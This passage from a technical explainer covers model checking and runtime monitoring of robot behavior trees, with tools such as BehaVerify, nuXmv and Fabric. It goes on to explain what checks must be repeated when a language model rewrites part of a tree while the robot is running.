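
After either alarm, the drone moves one square instead of two. Suppose it flies two squares down, then plans to fly two squares up. The reversal monitor cuts the second move to one square, so the drone reaches a new position and doesn't repeat the loop. The requirement "always eventually reach the goal" has no deadline and can't be monitored directly, so the researchers monitored a simple pattern that they knew would keep the drone from reaching the goal.

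The researchers also generated monitors with NASA's Copilot tool. The speed was similar, but Copilot's reversal monitor reported each violation one step late, as documented in its tutorial. This delay matters because the drone has already turned back by then. Another tool, NuRV, can include a model of the whole system in its monitors, so it may be able to predict violations well in advance. However, its smallest monitor for this task was 26 megabytes, while BehaVerify's largest was 582 kilobytes.

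The response to an alarm is a new behavior, so it needs checking too. BehaVerify can translate the tree and its monitors together into a model for nuXmv. nuXmv confirmed that the drone with both monitors never hits an obstacle. It found a run that ends in a crash when the collision monitor was left out, and an endless loop when the reversal monitor was left out. Proving that the drone always reaches its goal was much harder. The proof took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid (9 × 9 squares), and the researchers did not complete it for any other grid.

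The R1 monitors only report a violation, and somebody else has to act on it. The delivery robot could respond by itself if its author put the alarm at the far left of the tree:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── alarm?                    (condition)
│   └── stop and call for help    (action)
└── existing tree
```

This branch works only while the tree keeps ticking. If "deliver" blocks the tick while waiting for a map, the tree cannot test the alarm. A monitor for stalled ticks therefore has to run as a separate program that can stop the motors itself. Fabric, a state-machine system by Ratnayake and colleagues, has a safeguard of this kind. It exchanges a regular "heartbeat" signal with the software that runs the robot's skills, in case Fabric itself fails. A monitor can also intervene between the tree and the skills. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers monitoring and enforcement for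 ROS 2 actions, the interface through which programs start and cancel long tasks such as driving to a room.

Stopping is not always the right response. A drone has to land, and a delivery robot that stops in a lift doorway blocks the lift. In Ingrand's runs of the drone tree, random faults in the battery level or the position estimate made the drone land, as the tree's author intended. Ingrand also suggests using monitors instead when a model has too many states to check. Monitors can limit the damage from a fault, but only after the robot has encountered it.

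### Plans that change while the robot runs

The checks described so far cover only a plan that stays the same during execution, but in BTGenBot-2 a language model can rewrite part of the tree while the robot is running it. When a leaf returns failure, the software records the leaf's position in the tree and the contents of the blackboard. If no fallback or retry in the tree solves the problem, the model writes a new subtree, and the software replaces the old one with it once it passes static validation. Izzo and colleagues report that one correction was enough in nearly all cases.

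Fabric can replace the whole plan while it is running. A plan can include a step that loads a new plan, and events that the plan doesn't handle can lead to a step where the language model writes a new one. Fabric checks whether a new plan is compatible with the robot's skills.

Neither check covers the order of actions over time. Suppose "recharge" fails because another robot occupies the charger. The model rewrites the charging branch because the failure occurred there. It might write a fallback that tries "recharge" and, if that fails, runs "deliver". Both names are on the permitted list and the new tree passes validation, but the robot now makes deliveries with a low battery.

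A new subtree affects the earlier results differently:

| Earlier result | After the change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Static validation | doesn't cover the new nodes | validate the new subtree |
| List of variables that each leaf may write | may be incomplete | add the new leaves and look for conflicts |
| Invariants, LTL and CTL properties | lapse for the whole tree | run the model checker on the whole tree |
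| Proof that the robot reaches its goal | lapses | check that every new action leads toward the goal |
| Estimated probability | lapses | simulate new runs |
| Table of a neural network's answers | still correct for the same network | nothing |
| Monitor for a physical limit, such as 20 percent charge | still works | nothing |
| Monitor that refers to a particular leaf | may never raise an alarm again | compare its names with the new tree |

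The model checker has to run on the whole tree because branches share variables and priorities. For example, a new parcel branch that switches off the charging bit breaks the charging branch, even though nobody edited that branch.

The check also needs a different starting point, because the original proof begins with the robot's state when it is switched on, but a new plan takes over in the middle of a run, perhaps with a parcel in the gripper and the battery at 50 percent. The simplest remedy is to check the new plan from every combination of variable values, and the delivery robot has only 12. When the plan changes, as when the mode changes, the software also has to halt any running action and keep the charging bit.

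An author can avoid repeating some of this checking by deciding in advance which part of the tree may change. In the delivery robot's model, a single placeholder leaf can replace the parcel branch. The leaf may drive, grip or return any value at any time, but may not write the charging bit. If the battery invariant holds for this model, it holds for every parcel branch that respects the same limits, so a language model can rewrite that branch without a new battery check. Each new leaf must still return promptly, and "recharge" must not fail, because the root would then move on to the parcel branch. A "stop and call for help" action placed directly after "recharge" would cover that failure. Properties of the parcel branch itself, such as "deliver only when holding a parcel", still need a new check after each rewrite.

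Ingrand considers it impossible to model-check a tree while a planner keeps modifying it. This is clearly right for models as large as the drone tree or the Nav2 tree, whose states took more than an hour to list. But checking a tree with a few dozen states should take well under a second, while a language model needs several seconds to write the subtree. The robot has to wait for the new plan anyway, and it should do so in a safe place. If the check fails or runs out of time, the robot can use a short plan that somebody has already approved, such as driving to the charger and calling for help.
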